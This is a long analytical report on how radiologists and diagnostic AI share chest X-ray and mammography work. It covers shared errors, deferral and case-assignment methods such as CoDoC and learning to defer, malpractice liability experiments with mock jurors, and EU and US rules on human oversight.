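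Woznitza's trial shows how long patients can wait when the radiologist and the AI both report a normal X-ray. The researchers randomly assigned days on which the AI moved suspicious X-rays up the reading list, and found that this did not shorten the time to a CT scan or a cancer diagnosis. Radiologists could see the AI output on all days. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers grouped the 558 patients who turned out to have lung cancer by what the radiologist and the AI had reported:

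| Chest X-ray result | Patients with lung cancer | Median time to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Both abnormal | 450 | 38 days |
| Only the radiologist's report abnormal | 22 | 50 days |
| Only the AI output abnormal | 53 | 106 days |
| Both normal | 33 | 177 days |

A system that drew attention to disagreements could have helped with some of the 75 patients in the middle rows, but not with the 33 who waited longest. Some of those 33 may have had tumours that nobody could have seen on an X-ray, so their X-rays were not necessarily misread. "Abnormal" meant any abnormality, so for some of the 450, the radiologist and the AI may both have reported something other than the tumour.

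Sanchez and colleagues built in protections against automation bias. Their system can ask about a finding the AI missed, requires an answer when the finding is urgent, and is designed to hide the AI's answer in disputed cases. Radiologists can always remove an included finding or search for another. These measures could work well when the system predicts disagreement, but when it predicts agreement, the only protection is the radiologist's own attention, which the system is designed to direct elsewhere.

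### Checking cases on which both agree

A hospital could reduce the risk of shared false alarms by requiring the radiologist to answer yes or no for every urgent finding, even those the system would otherwise include automatically. This would add little to the total under the researchers' point system. DrAid and the radiologist agreed that a pneumothorax was present about 1.3 times per 100 X-rays. Counting each of these as 5 points instead of 1.5 would add fewer than 5 points to a baseline of about 3,000.

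Looking for shared misses takes much more work, because the radiologist would have to answer the same question for the about 97 X-rays on which neither the radiologist nor the AI reported a pneumothorax. At 4 extra points each, this would add about 390 points, or 13 percent, for a single finding.

The prediction quality model could help select cases for a second opinion. The proposed system requests one when the radiologist rejects an AI output that the model rates as reliable. A hospital could also request one when the radiologist accepts an output that the model rates as unreliable, since the radiologist and the AI are more likely to both be wrong in those cases. The monitor that Fang and colleagues built could be used this way for brain bleeds, because it rates the AI's output without using the radiologist's answer.

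Rechecking only the disagreements would leave shared errors uncounted. This known statistical mistake is called discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (1998), a paper on laboratory tests, shows that it usually makes a test look more accurate than it is. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* also highlights its problems.

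Suppose that, for the 1,000 hypothetical scans, perfect experts settle the 132 disagreements and the hospital assumes that the radiologist and the AI are right whenever they agree. The hospital would count 29 patients as diseased, 24 whom both flagged and 5 from the disagreements. The AI flagged 27 of these, so its sensitivity would appear to be 93 percent instead of the true 85 percent. The radiologist's would appear to be 90 percent instead of 80. Both estimates are biased upward because the hospital counted every patient flagged by both as diseased, including the false alarms, and counted the diseased patient they both missed as healthy.

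Random second readings can measure shared errors, but they would catch few of them. The AI and the report agreed on about 65,000 X-rays in Woznitza's trial. A random 5 percent sample would require about 3,250 extra readings and would include one or two of the 33 cancers in patients whose X-rays both had classed as normal. The second reader might not see those cancers either.

Adding cases of agreement would also improve the blind second opinions that Sanchez and colleagues propose. If second readers were asked only about disputed cases, they would soon realise this. Including random cases would make it harder for them to infer that a case is disputed just because they received it.

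### Second opinions in practice

A commercial service already includes a step similar to the second opinion. After a radiologist signs a report, the software compares it with its own analysis of the image and looks for findings the report left out. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024) tested the service on 25,104 X-rays from two Dutch hospitals.

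| Step | X-rays |
|---|---|
| Analysed by the software | 25,104 |
| Flagged as a possible missed finding | 5,289 |
| Judged a relevant miss by the company's radiologist | 47 |
| Confirmed by the hospital's radiologist | 35 |

The confirmed misses were 25 lung nodules, 6 pneumothoraces and 4 consolidations. The company's radiologist reviewed all the flags in less than five hours, about three seconds each, because most were obviously wrong. Other flags arose because the report had used a general phrase, such as "known extensive disease", instead of naming each finding.

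Only about one flag in 150 led to a confirmed miss. Randomly sending 5 percent of these flags for review, as in Sanchez's simulation, would have found about two of the 35 confirmed misses. The value of the second-opinion step therefore depends almost entirely on the prediction quality model, which Sanchez and colleagues did not build. They say they could not, because they had only one reading of each X-ray and no way to tell a faulty AI output from a case on which experts would disagree.

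Unlike their proposal, the Dutch service let its reviewer see the AI output and the original report, which makes it easier to dismiss a flag quickly. Nobody checked the 5,242 flags the reviewer dismissed, so the study gives only a minimum for the number of relevant misses.

### Later disagreement models

In *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) collected readings of 50,312 chest X-rays from 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries, with at least two readers for each image. They measured how often people disagreed with three AI models that interpret images and text (GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and MedGemma 1.5), and trained another model to predict that disagreement from the X-ray.

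The observed rate of disagreement averaged 32.3 percent and the predicted rate 35.1 percent. For six of the nine categories reported, the two rates were within 5 percentage points of each other. But close averages don't show that the model can identify the X-rays on which people and AI will disagree, because a model that predicted 35 percent for every X-ray would match the overall average just as well.

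Disagreement was about six times as common as in the Nam Dinh table. The AI models were different, and the human readers had not seen their answers, so these were independent disagreements. False alerts would be a smaller problem at this rate. A model that detected 80 percent of disagreements and wrongly flagged 10 percent of agreements would be right in 79 percent of its alerts. However, it would raise an alert for about a third of all findings, far too many to put at the top of a screen.

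The results also show why a hospital can't use agreement between AI models to measure how well they agree with people. For pneumothorax, the AI models disagreed with each other 20.9 percent of the time and with human readers 34.0 percent of the time. For atelectasis, they disagreed more often with each other (52.9 percent) than with human readers (38.4 percent).

Sharma and colleagues write that earlier work has shown that predicting disagreement reduces both automation bias and workload. Sanchez's simulation involved no readers, so it can't support the claim about automation bias, and it supports the claim about workload only if the assumed points are right. Sanchez and colleagues planned a separate user study to test both claims, but it does not appear to have been published.

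In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) report a large experiment outside radiology in which an algorithm gave advice only when it was likely to benefit the person deciding. People made better decisions with this system than with advice that appeared every time. The algorithm was designed to identify when advice would be useful, which is different from predicting when someone will reject it.

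Pranav Rajpurkar, the senior author of Sanchez's study, has since argued for a larger change. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, he and a co-author propose giving the AI and the radiologist different parts of the work.

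## Deciding which cases go to the AI, the radiologist or both

In the interface that Sanchez and colleagues designed, a radiologist still reads every scan. A hospital could instead let the AI read some scans alone, give others to a radiologist working without AI, and show radiologists the AI output only where it helps. It would need a rule for assigning each scan.

### Comparing the cost of each option

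The basic rule is to choose whichever option has the lowest expected cost for that scan:

AI alone = expected cost of the AI's errors

radiologist alone = expected cost of the radiologist's unaided errors + cost of the radiologist's time

radiologist with AI = expected cost of the radiologist's errors with AI + cost of the radiologist's time

Suppose an error costs 100 points and a radiologist's reading costs 2. The AI is well calibrated, so when it gives a 2 percent probability of disease and reports a normal scan, it is wrong 2 percent of the time. With these invented error rates, the best choice changes with the AI's confidence:

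| AI's probability of disease | AI alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% wrong, 2 points | 5% wrong, 7 points | 3% wrong, 5 points | AI alone |
| 20% | 20% wrong, 20 points | 12% wrong, 14 points | 9% wrong, 11 points | Radiologist with AI |
| 50% | 50% wrong, 50 points | 15% wrong, 17 points | 18% wrong, 20 points | Radiologist alone |

In the last row, the radiologist does better without the AI's prediction. This happened in the chest X-ray experiment when the AI's probability was in the middle of the range.

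The result also depends on how much worse a missed disease is than a false alarm. If the penalty is 1,000 points for a miss and 100 for a false alarm, the AI's errors in the first row come to 20 points, because they are all misses. If the assisted radiologist's 3 percent error rate consists of 1 percent misses and 2 percent false alarms, that option comes to 14 points including time, so AI alone is no longer the best choice. Someone has to set these values before an algorithm can apply the rule. The algorithm estimates how likely each option is to be wrong on a particular scan.

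### Learning to defer

An AI can learn when to hand a case to a person. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two functions together: a classifier that makes a diagnosis and a rejector that decides whether the classifier or the expert should make it. If all errors are equally bad and the expert's time is free, the best rejector defers whenever

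probability of the classifier's most likely diagnosis ≤ probability that the expert is right

For each case, the training data must contain the image, the correct diagnosis and the expert's decision. One decision per case is enough. The expert may have information that the AI lacks, such as the patient's history, as long as the method can learn to tell from the images when the expert tends to be right.

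Mozannar and Sontag train both functions at once by treating "defer" as an extra answer, so a network that chooses between pneumonia and no pneumonia gets a third output. Training always rewards the network for giving the correct diagnosis, but rewards it for deferring only on cases the expert got right.

Suppose that among patients whose X-rays look alike to the AI, 70 percent have pneumonia, and the expert diagnoses 80 percent of these patients correctly. With enough data, the three outputs settle at

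pneumonia = 0.7 / 1.8 = 0.39

no pneumonia = 0.3 / 1.8 = 0.17

defer = 0.8 / 1.8 = 0.44

The largest output is "defer", which is correct because the expert is right more often than the classifier would be.

A developer could instead train an ordinary classifier, train a second model to predict the expert's accuracy, and use whichever of the classifier and the expert is more likely to be right. With unlimited data and a flexible enough classifier, this leads to the same rule. Mozannar and Sontag show how this approach can fail when the classifier is limited. In their example, the expert is always right about the larger of two groups of patients. A simple classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and does badly on each. If it is trained with the rejector, it can be fitted to just the smaller group, where the expert needs help.

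Early tests of the algorithm covered everyday images, hate speech and chest X-rays. In the chest X-ray test, a computer generated the experts' decisions. Such a test can show that the algorithm finds a pattern of strengths and weaknesses built into a simulated expert, but real radiologists' errors may be less regular, and radiologists may behave differently once the system is in use.

### Deferral with a commercial product

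A hospital can't retrain a commercial product together with a rejector, because regulators authorise a fixed version and the manufacturer keeps its workings private. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, designed a system called CoDoC that works with such products. It uses only the AI's score:

1. The developers collect past cases with the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis.
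2. CoDoC estimates how the accuracy of the AI and of the clinicians varies with the score.
3. It finds the range of scores in which the clinicians do better, given how the hospital weighs sensitivity against specificity.
4. For a new case, the AI decides alone unless its score falls in that range. If it does, clinicians read the scan in the usual way, without AI.

Step 2 is difficult because cancers are rare, so few past cases with cancer have any given score. Many score ranges may fit the past cases equally well but perform differently on new ones. CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores, which gives a single answer. Smoothing made almost no difference with large sets of past cases, but with a small American set it did better than searching directly for the best cut-offs.

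#### The mammography results

The largest test used the records of 25,856 women screened in England, 414 of whom had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. The researchers calculated retrospectively what would have happened if CoDoC had chosen between the AI's answer and the decisions radiologists had already made.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
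| First radiologist alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Double reading with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

With the first setting, CoDoC would have found about three more cancers than double reading and raised about 200 fewer false alarms. The abstract reports a 25 percent reduction in false alarms, but the reduction calculated from the specificities is about 20 percent. Readings would have fallen from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman, which implies the AI would have decided about two-thirds of cases without a radiologist.

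With the second setting, CoDoC would have found about 14 more cancers but raised about 250 more false alarms. That is less attractive than Dvijotham and colleagues make it sound when they describe the setting as finding more cancers at "non-inferior" specificity. Their test allowed specificity to fall by up to 5 percentage points, and the extra false alarms come from an actual fall of 1 point.

CoDoC also did well with a different AI on 7,074 breast examinations from New York. It raised specificity from the radiologists' 84.5 percent to 90.9 percent, kept sensitivity the same, and reduced readings by 53 percent. But the test set contained only about 30 cancers, so one more missed cancer would have lowered sensitivity by about 3 points.

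#### When there is nothing to gain from deferral

Deferring cases to the radiologist helps only if the radiologist is right on enough of the cases that the AI gets wrong, and if the AI's score can be used to identify those cases. Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on data from 23,954 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh, with five commercial programs that use chest X-rays to select patients for tuberculosis testing. CoDoC reduced false positives with three of the programs, but not with the two most accurate.

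The researchers tested whether a better rule could have helped by letting the system learn from the test's own answers and defer on up to ten separate ranges of scores. It still hardly improved on the two programs. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before paying for a deferral system. A negative result would apply only to rules based on the score, since a model that also used the image or the patient's history might still find cases to defer.

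None of these tests measured how radiologists behave when they receive only the cases an AI has passed to them. Google DeepMind (2023) described the settings as hypothetical when it announced the work.

### Measuring how people respond to the AI

CoDoC chooses between the AI and a clinician who cannot see its output. To decide whether to show the output as well, a hospital needs to know how people respond to it. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, show that under certain assumptions it is enough to measure how often the AI gives each probability and how accurate people are when they see that probability.

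They call the second measurement V(*x*), the share of cases that people classify correctly when a calibrated AI shows them probability *x*. An AI deciding alone is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The AI should therefore decide alone when

V(*x*) < max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

If an AI gives a 90 percent probability and people who see that number are right 80 percent of the time, they would be right more often if they always followed the AI, so the designer should automate those cases. If people combined the evidence perfectly, they would never do worse than the AI they see, and the rule would automate nothing. V is a "sufficient statistic" because the designer doesn't need to know whether people do worse because of overconfidence, distrust or lack of effort.

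The experiment tested fact-checking by members of the public. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements were true while seeing the probability that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave for each being true. They did worse than the AI when its probability was below 33 percent or above 69 percent. When it was 50 percent, they were right 62 percent of the time. They also spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it was completely unsure.

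From these results, the researchers predicted the accuracy of several ways of dividing the work:

| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI when confident, people otherwise | AI's probability | 75.1% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | No AI prediction for the individual statement | 74.8% |
| People always | AI's probability | 73.5% |
| People always | One of three levels, like a traffic light | 73.2% |
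| AI always | – | 73.3% |
| People always | No AI prediction for the individual statement | 67.3% |

In the second stage, new participants tried all of these versions except the fully automated one. Measured accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction for each version. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability for the rest made no detectable difference. When people had to decide every case, seeing the probability helped considerably, and the three-level signal worked about as well as the exact number.

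The original experiment with 227 radiologists led to a similar conclusion. According to its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), a radiologist assisted by AI would rarely be the best choice for a case unless radiologists could learn to combine the evidence better.

The method needs more testing before a hospital could rely on it. It assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. That assumption is unlikely to hold if their evidence overlaps heavily with the AI's. In the fact-checking experiment, people's unaided judgments correlated only weakly with the AI's (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones). Radiologists and AI judge the same image, so their evidence probably overlaps more than it did in that experiment.

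The best way to divide cases can also change as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o, the best design would send a much smaller, though still substantial, share of statements to people. That design would be barely more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

### A test on radiologists' chest X-ray readings

*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* tests sending cases to the AI, the radiologist or both, using real readings by the 159 radiologists in the largest group of the original experiment. The researchers trained a model on 259 chest X-rays to predict how well each option would do, then used it to assign 65 others. The model's inputs were the image, the AI's probability and the finding in question. Because the model predicts each option's outcome separately, a hospital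 could change the price of a radiologist's time without retraining the model.

The score is 1 minus the average distance between the stated probability and the correct answer. A time penalty of 0.02 therefore means a reading is worthwhile only if it brings the probability at least 2 percentage points closer to the correct answer. The researchers compared their assignments with using a single option for every case, whichever had done best on the training X-rays.

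| Finding | Cost of radiologist's time | Cases sent to a radiologist | Score after time cost | Score with one option for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity | 0 | 94% | 0.795 | 0.771 |
| Airspace opacity | 0.02 | 54% | 0.763 | 0.751 |
| Airspace opacity | 0.05 | 8% | 0.716 | 0.697 |
| Cardiomediastinal abnormality | 0 | 79% | 0.768 | 0.743 |
| Cardiomediastinal abnormality | 0.02 | 2% | 0.767 | 0.723 |
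| Cardiomediastinal abnormality | 0.05 | 0% | 0.768 | 0.768 |

At a cost of 0.10 or more, the model sent every case to the AI.

Much of the gain comes from treating the two findings differently, which doesn't require a model. The AI alone scored 0.768 on cardiomediastinal abnormality and 0.697 on airspace opacity, while radiologists with AI scored 0.743 and 0.771 before any time penalty. With a time penalty of 0.02, a hospital that used the AI alone for the first finding and a radiologist with AI for the second would have averaged 0.760, compared with 0.765 for the model and 0.737 for using one option for both findings. With a penalty of 0.05, this simple rule would have slightly beaten the model. The rule was chosen after seeing the test results, which favors it, but the comparison suggests that hospitals should try assigning cases by finding before trying anything more complicated. With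 only 65 test X-rays, small differences could also be due to chance.

A radiologist can't always leave individual findings to the AI, though. If the AI decides about the heart and the radiologist about the lungs, the radiologist still has to open the X-ray and will see the heart. This would save much less time than calculated, because the calculation counts the time for each finding separately.

The paper also treats the information shown to the radiologist as part of the decision. It cites work by Bondi and colleagues in which people did better when they were told that the AI had deferred but did not see its prediction. A hospital that sends a doubtful scan to a radiologist must decide whether to tell them that the AI deferred.

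### How assignment changes the radiologist's work

Once the AI handles some of the cases alone, the cases left for the radiologist are no longer a typical sample. In the earlier hypothetical set of 1,000 scans, suppose the AI alone clears the 885 scans it doesn't flag, and the radiologist reads only the 115 flagged scans.

| | Radiologist reads all 1,000 | Radiologist reads the 115 flagged scans |
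|---|---|---|
| Scans that show disease | 2% | 15% |
| Diseased patients found | 16 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| False alarms | 49 | 10 |
| Radiologist's specificity on the scans they read | 95% | 90% |

The hospital avoids 885 readings and 39 false alarms but finds two fewer diseased patients. The radiologist judges each scan the same way as before, but their specificity falls because the healthy scans that remain are the ones that look suspicious. A manager who compared the two periods might wrongly conclude that the radiologist had become careless.

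Taking the scans that the AI tags as normal off radiologists' lists also saves a smaller share of reading time than the share of scans removed. In German screening, radiologists typically spent about half as long on mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal as on unclassified ones. If a list contained equal numbers of each, removing those tagged as normal would save only about 35 percent of the reading time.

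The radiologist's judgment will probably change too. A radiologist who knows that one scan in seven shows disease, instead of one in 50, has good reason to call more scans abnormal. They might find 15 diseased patients instead of 14 but raise 30 false alarms instead of 10. They may also tire faster on a list with no easy scans, or search harder because they know every scan is doubtful.

Mozannar and Sontag's method and CoDoC are both trained on decisions that people made before the system existed, and rely on people being just as accurate on the same cases afterward. If their accuracy changes, the rule may send cases to the wrong reader. In the first table of this section, an assisted radiologist is wrong on 9 percent of scans with an AI probability of 20 percent. If the new workload raised that error rate to 19 percent, the option's total would be 21 points, slightly worse than the AI alone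 at 20. A rule fitted to the old records would keep sending those scans to the assisted radiologist.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky allow for one kind of adaptation. When they calculate people's accuracy on the remaining cases, they account for what people learn from the AI passing a case on. Their participants judged only 40 statements each in the second stage, so the experiment can't show how habits or skills change over months.

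A hospital could update the rule as behaviour changes, but only if it keeps collecting data on every option. The method in the mechanism-design paper requires each option to have some chance of being chosen for every kind of case. If the AI alone always reads the scans it is confident about, the hospital won't learn how well its radiologists would now read them. Sending a small random share of those scans to radiologists would provide that data.

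### Separate roles or a radiologist on every scan

Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol argue for separating the roles of AI and radiologist because radiologists often fail to benefit from seeing the AI's output while they read. They describe three arrangements. The AI can prepare a case, for example by summarising the patient's history, before the radiologist interprets the images. The radiologist can interpret the images first and then have the AI draft the report. Or the hospital can assign whole cases, some to the AI alone and some to a radiologist. In 2026 the head of New York's public hospitals proposed a form of the third arrangement, in which AI would read some scans without a radiologist.

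Rare failures are hard to detect in advance, which is one reason to keep a radiologist on every scan. If an AI makes no mistakes on 300 examples of an uncommon disease, its true miss rate could be as high as about 1 percent, and a hospital may take years to see 300 examples. Assigning cases by confidence doesn't solve this, because an AI can be wrong even when its confidence is high, and other models can make the same mistakes, as Fang's five networks did on some brain bleeds.

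An AI may also check for fewer diseases than a radiologist does. The programs in the CoDoC test checked only for tuberculosis, whereas a radiologist reading the same X-ray might notice another disease. Dvijotham and colleagues acknowledge that their accuracy figures don't account for this. A radiologist can also use the patient's history, which improved accuracy in the original experiment. Future systems could cover more diseases and use the history too, so these limitations apply more to current products than to autonomous reading in general.

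In the longer term, radiologists might lose skill. They learn what normal variation looks like by reading thousands of normal scans, which are the first ones a hospital would give to the AI. The colonoscopy study that Sánchez cites suggests that such a loss is possible, but nobody has measured the effect of removing most normal scans from radiologists' work.

Responsibility for mistakes also matters when deciding which cases go to the AI. When a radiologist signs a report, the patient and the referring doctor know who made the judgment and whom to ask about it. If the AI reads alone, the hospital has to name someone to investigate its errors and give that person the authority to switch it off.

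But a radiologist protects patients only by actually examining the scan, and the experienced readers in Taib's experiment often overlooked cancers that the AI had not marked. A radiologist who approves hundreds of scans that the AI has classified as normal may do little more than sign them off, and could make better use of the time on difficult cases.

If a hospital lets the AI read some scans alone, it could estimate how often the AI misses disease by having radiologists read a random sample of those scans without seeing the AI's output. At the rates in the hypothetical example, the AI would clear 88,500 of 100,000 scans, including 300 from patients with the disease. In a 5 percent sample, radiologists would read about 4,400 of the cleared scans, including those of about 15 patients with the disease, and would find the disease in about 10. That is enough to notice a large rise in misses,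 but no radiologist would look at the scans of the other 285 or so patients with the disease.

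## Liability and the legal duty of human oversight

A radiologist who overrides an AI takes a legal risk as well as a medical one. If the AI correctly flagged a disease, the patient's lawyer can tell a court that the radiologist dismissed the flag. Radiologists who expect to be blamed may act on a flag they believe is wrong.

### How expected blame changes a decision

A radiologist who weighs legal risk along with the patient's interests would recommend a follow-up scan when

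probability of disease > cost of the scan / (harm to the patient from a miss + chance of losing a lawsuit × cost of losing it)

Suppose the scan counts as a loss of 1 point, a missed disease as a loss of 10 for the patient, and a lost lawsuit as a loss of 20 for the radiologist. If the radiologist expects to lose half the lawsuits over diseases the AI also missed, the threshold is 1 / (10 + 10), or 5 percent. If they expect to lose 73 percent when the AI had flagged the disease, the threshold falls to 1 / (10 + 14.6), or 4.1 percent.

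A radiologist who has already taken the flag into account and puts the probability of disease at 4.5 percent would therefore order the scan only because the flag is on record, since their medical judgment is the same whether or not it is recorded. The example exaggerates the effect by assuming that every missed disease leads to a lawsuit.

### What mock jurors decided

The 50 and 73 percent figures come from an experiment published in *NEJM AI* and described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The psychologist Michael Bernstein and his colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to judge a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed or lung cancer.

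The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the story. One did not mention AI. In the others, the AI had either missed the abnormality too or flagged it, with or without information about the AI's error rate. These are the results for the brain bleed:

| What participants were told | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
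| The AI also missed the bleed, with its error rate | About 33% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that, for the lung cancer, 78.7 percent sided with the patient when the AI had flagged it, which was also a larger share than when the AI had missed it.

In the brain bleed case, a correct flag from the AI raised the radiologist's legal risk more than a miss by the AI lowered it. Compared with no AI, the share who sided against the radiologist was about 17 points higher when the AI flagged the bleed and about 6 points lower when the AI missed it, though the 6-point difference could be chance.

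Information about error rates also helped radiologists who had contradicted a correct flag. Bernstein suggests that people tend to assume AI is never wrong and are more forgiving once they learn otherwise. For an override, the error rate among flags on scans that the radiologist independently called normal is more relevant than the rate among all flags. In the hypothetical example of 1,000 scans, 88 of the 91 flags on such scans were false (97 percent), compared with 98 of all 115 flags (85 percent). A hospital can calculate the more relevant rate only if it has recorded radiologists' independent readings.

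Courts also see an unrepresentative sample of overrides. If the radiologist dismissed all 91 of those flags, the 88 correct decisions would spare healthy patients further tests, and nobody would sue over them. Only the three patients with disease could claim a missed diagnosis. Jurors in these cases already know that the patient had the disease. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin's warning that once someone has pointed out an abnormality, it is hard to convince jurors that a trained radiologist should be excused for missing it. An AI flag makes the radiologist's defense harder, because it shows that the abnormality was detectable at the time.

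The participants read short written cases and decided alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides and deliberate together. Deliberation could strengthen or weaken the effect. In every version, the patient had the disease and was harmed, so the experiment can't show how jurors would judge a radiologist who accepted an AI's false positive and sent a healthy patient for a risky biopsy. There are also few legal precedents to compare with the results.

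### One reading or two

Whether a radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI result may also affect the verdict. In *The radiologist-AI workflow and the risk of medical malpractice claims* (2026), published in *Nature Health*, Bernstein and colleagues gave 282 participants the same case, in which the AI had flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist missed. About 75 percent of participants found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI result, compared with about 53 percent when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result. If the two groups were equal in size, the 22-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points.

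The patient was equally harmed in both versions, so participants credited the radiologist for the extra reading even though the radiologist still missed the bleed. This gives hospitals a possible legal reason to adopt sequential reading, separate from the weak evidence that it makes radiologists more accurate. AJMC (2026) notes that the result may not predict real verdicts, and that nobody knows whether a second reading would reduce liability when the AI has missed the abnormality.

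### Agreement with the AI outside radiology

In medicine more broadly, people also judge doctors more favourably when an AI agreed with them. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer) tested this on American adults in 2020. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on independent medical experts instead of juries.

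Participants read about a cancer patient who was harmed after a doctor gave either the standard chemotherapy dose or a different one. They rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. Comparing cases in which the patient received the same treatment shows the effect of the AI's agreement:

| Participants | Dose given | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
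|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 American adults | Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| 1,202 American adults | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 248 German doctors | Standard | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| 248 German doctors | Nonstandard | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| 1,358 German adults | Standard | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| 1,358 German adults | Nonstandard | 4.80 | 4.73 |

(The paper prints 6.07 as 60.07.)

Every group gave higher ratings when the AI had recommended the dose. The difference was significant for both doses among Americans, for the nonstandard dose among German doctors, and for the standard dose among German adults. German doctors were more lenient overall, but a system that relies on medical experts might still leave doctors under pressure to agree with the AI.

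Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that liability law need not stop doctors from using AI. Their results also suggest that the law could discourage doctors from correcting AI, especially when its advice matches standard care. But the experiment used only one case, about a chemotherapy dose, which can be checked against a guideline. A radiologist deciding whether a faint shadow is a tumour usually has no such standard answer.

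### Whether radiologists order extra tests

Defensive medicine means ordering tests or treatment mainly to avoid blame. Bernstein told Bettelheim he was concerned that radiologists would order more follow-up scans for this reason, which would raise costs and make patients anxious. The juror experiments make his concern plausible, but they did not measure what radiologists do.

The closest direct evidence comes from *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023). Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT. The first session had no AI. In the other three, the researchers showed them made-up AI results, 12 of which were wrong. The researchers told them in one session that the results would be saved, and in another that they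 would be deleted.

| Response to a wrong AI result | No AI | AI result to be deleted | AI result to be saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT recommended for a patient without cancer (8 false flags) | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |
| No CT recommended for a patient with cancer (4 missed cancers) | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

The difference between saved and deleted results was significant for false flags (*p* = 0.03) but not for missed cancers (*p* = 0.13). If this difference is real, a permanent record of the AI's results makes radiologists more likely to agree with the AI, so they would order fewer tests, not more, when it finds nothing.

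This is weak evidence for defensive practice. With only five radiologists, each session had 40 readings of X-rays with false flags, so the 5.5-point difference amounts to about two readings. The participants also knew they were in a study and could not be sued. However, a record with real legal consequences might have a larger effect. Two radiologists in the aneurysm experiment said they would feel legally obliged to follow up a mark they doubted. *Radiologist burnout* reports that fear of a lawsuit was a source of stress for more than half of respondents to a survey of breast radiologists, and that some institutions permanently store AI findings with the images.

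Researchers cannot yet tell from hospital data whether radiologists recommend follow-up to avoid liability or because the AI changed their minds. Legal pressure could explain why radiologists at the embolism sites came to reject fewer AI flags, but so could several other things. If some US states protect doctors who override AI and others do not, researchers could compare how follow-up recommendations for flagged scans change in the two groups of states.

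### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names. Radiology AI generally counts as high-risk if the EU's medical device rules require an independent body to assess it, as they do for most software that informs a diagnosis.

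These duties do not apply to medical devices yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most high-risk duties would not apply to them directly.

Article 14 concerns what the overseer can do, not how often they catch errors. A developer might try to meet the requirement on automation bias with a warning in the training material. But in the experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, a video about the weaknesses of AI did little to stop radiologists from following wrong suggestions. A hospital could have trained staff and a working override button and still miss most AI errors.

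Article 26 requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months unless other laws set a different period. Six months is too short to check many outcomes. In Woznitza's trial, the median time to diagnosis was 177 days for lung cancer patients whose X-rays both the radiologist and the AI had classified as normal. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months would lose the AI output for nearly half of these patients before their cancer was diagnosed.

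### US rules and professional guidance

The FDA regulates products and their manufacturers, not how doctors practise. Its regulation for cancer-diagnosis software requires the label to describe the intended reading protocol, the recommended training and the situations in which the software may fail.

US hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have contributed to. If both the AI and the radiologist miss a disease, the hospital can report any resulting death or serious injury only after someone discovers the miss and connects it to the software.

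Some states are adding their own rules. California has passed a law requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians retain independent judgment when they use clinical AI, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care*. The Federation of State Medical Boards began work on voluntary recommendations in October 2026.

Radiology societies advise hospitals to keep monitoring AI locally after installing it. The American College of Radiology runs a registry, Assess-AI, that lets hospitals compare AI outputs with their radiologists' reports and see how their results differ from those of other sites. These comparisons can reveal a sudden change in performance, but they can't show that oversight works, because radiologists who saw the AI's output may repeat its errors in their reports.

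### Who should pay for an error
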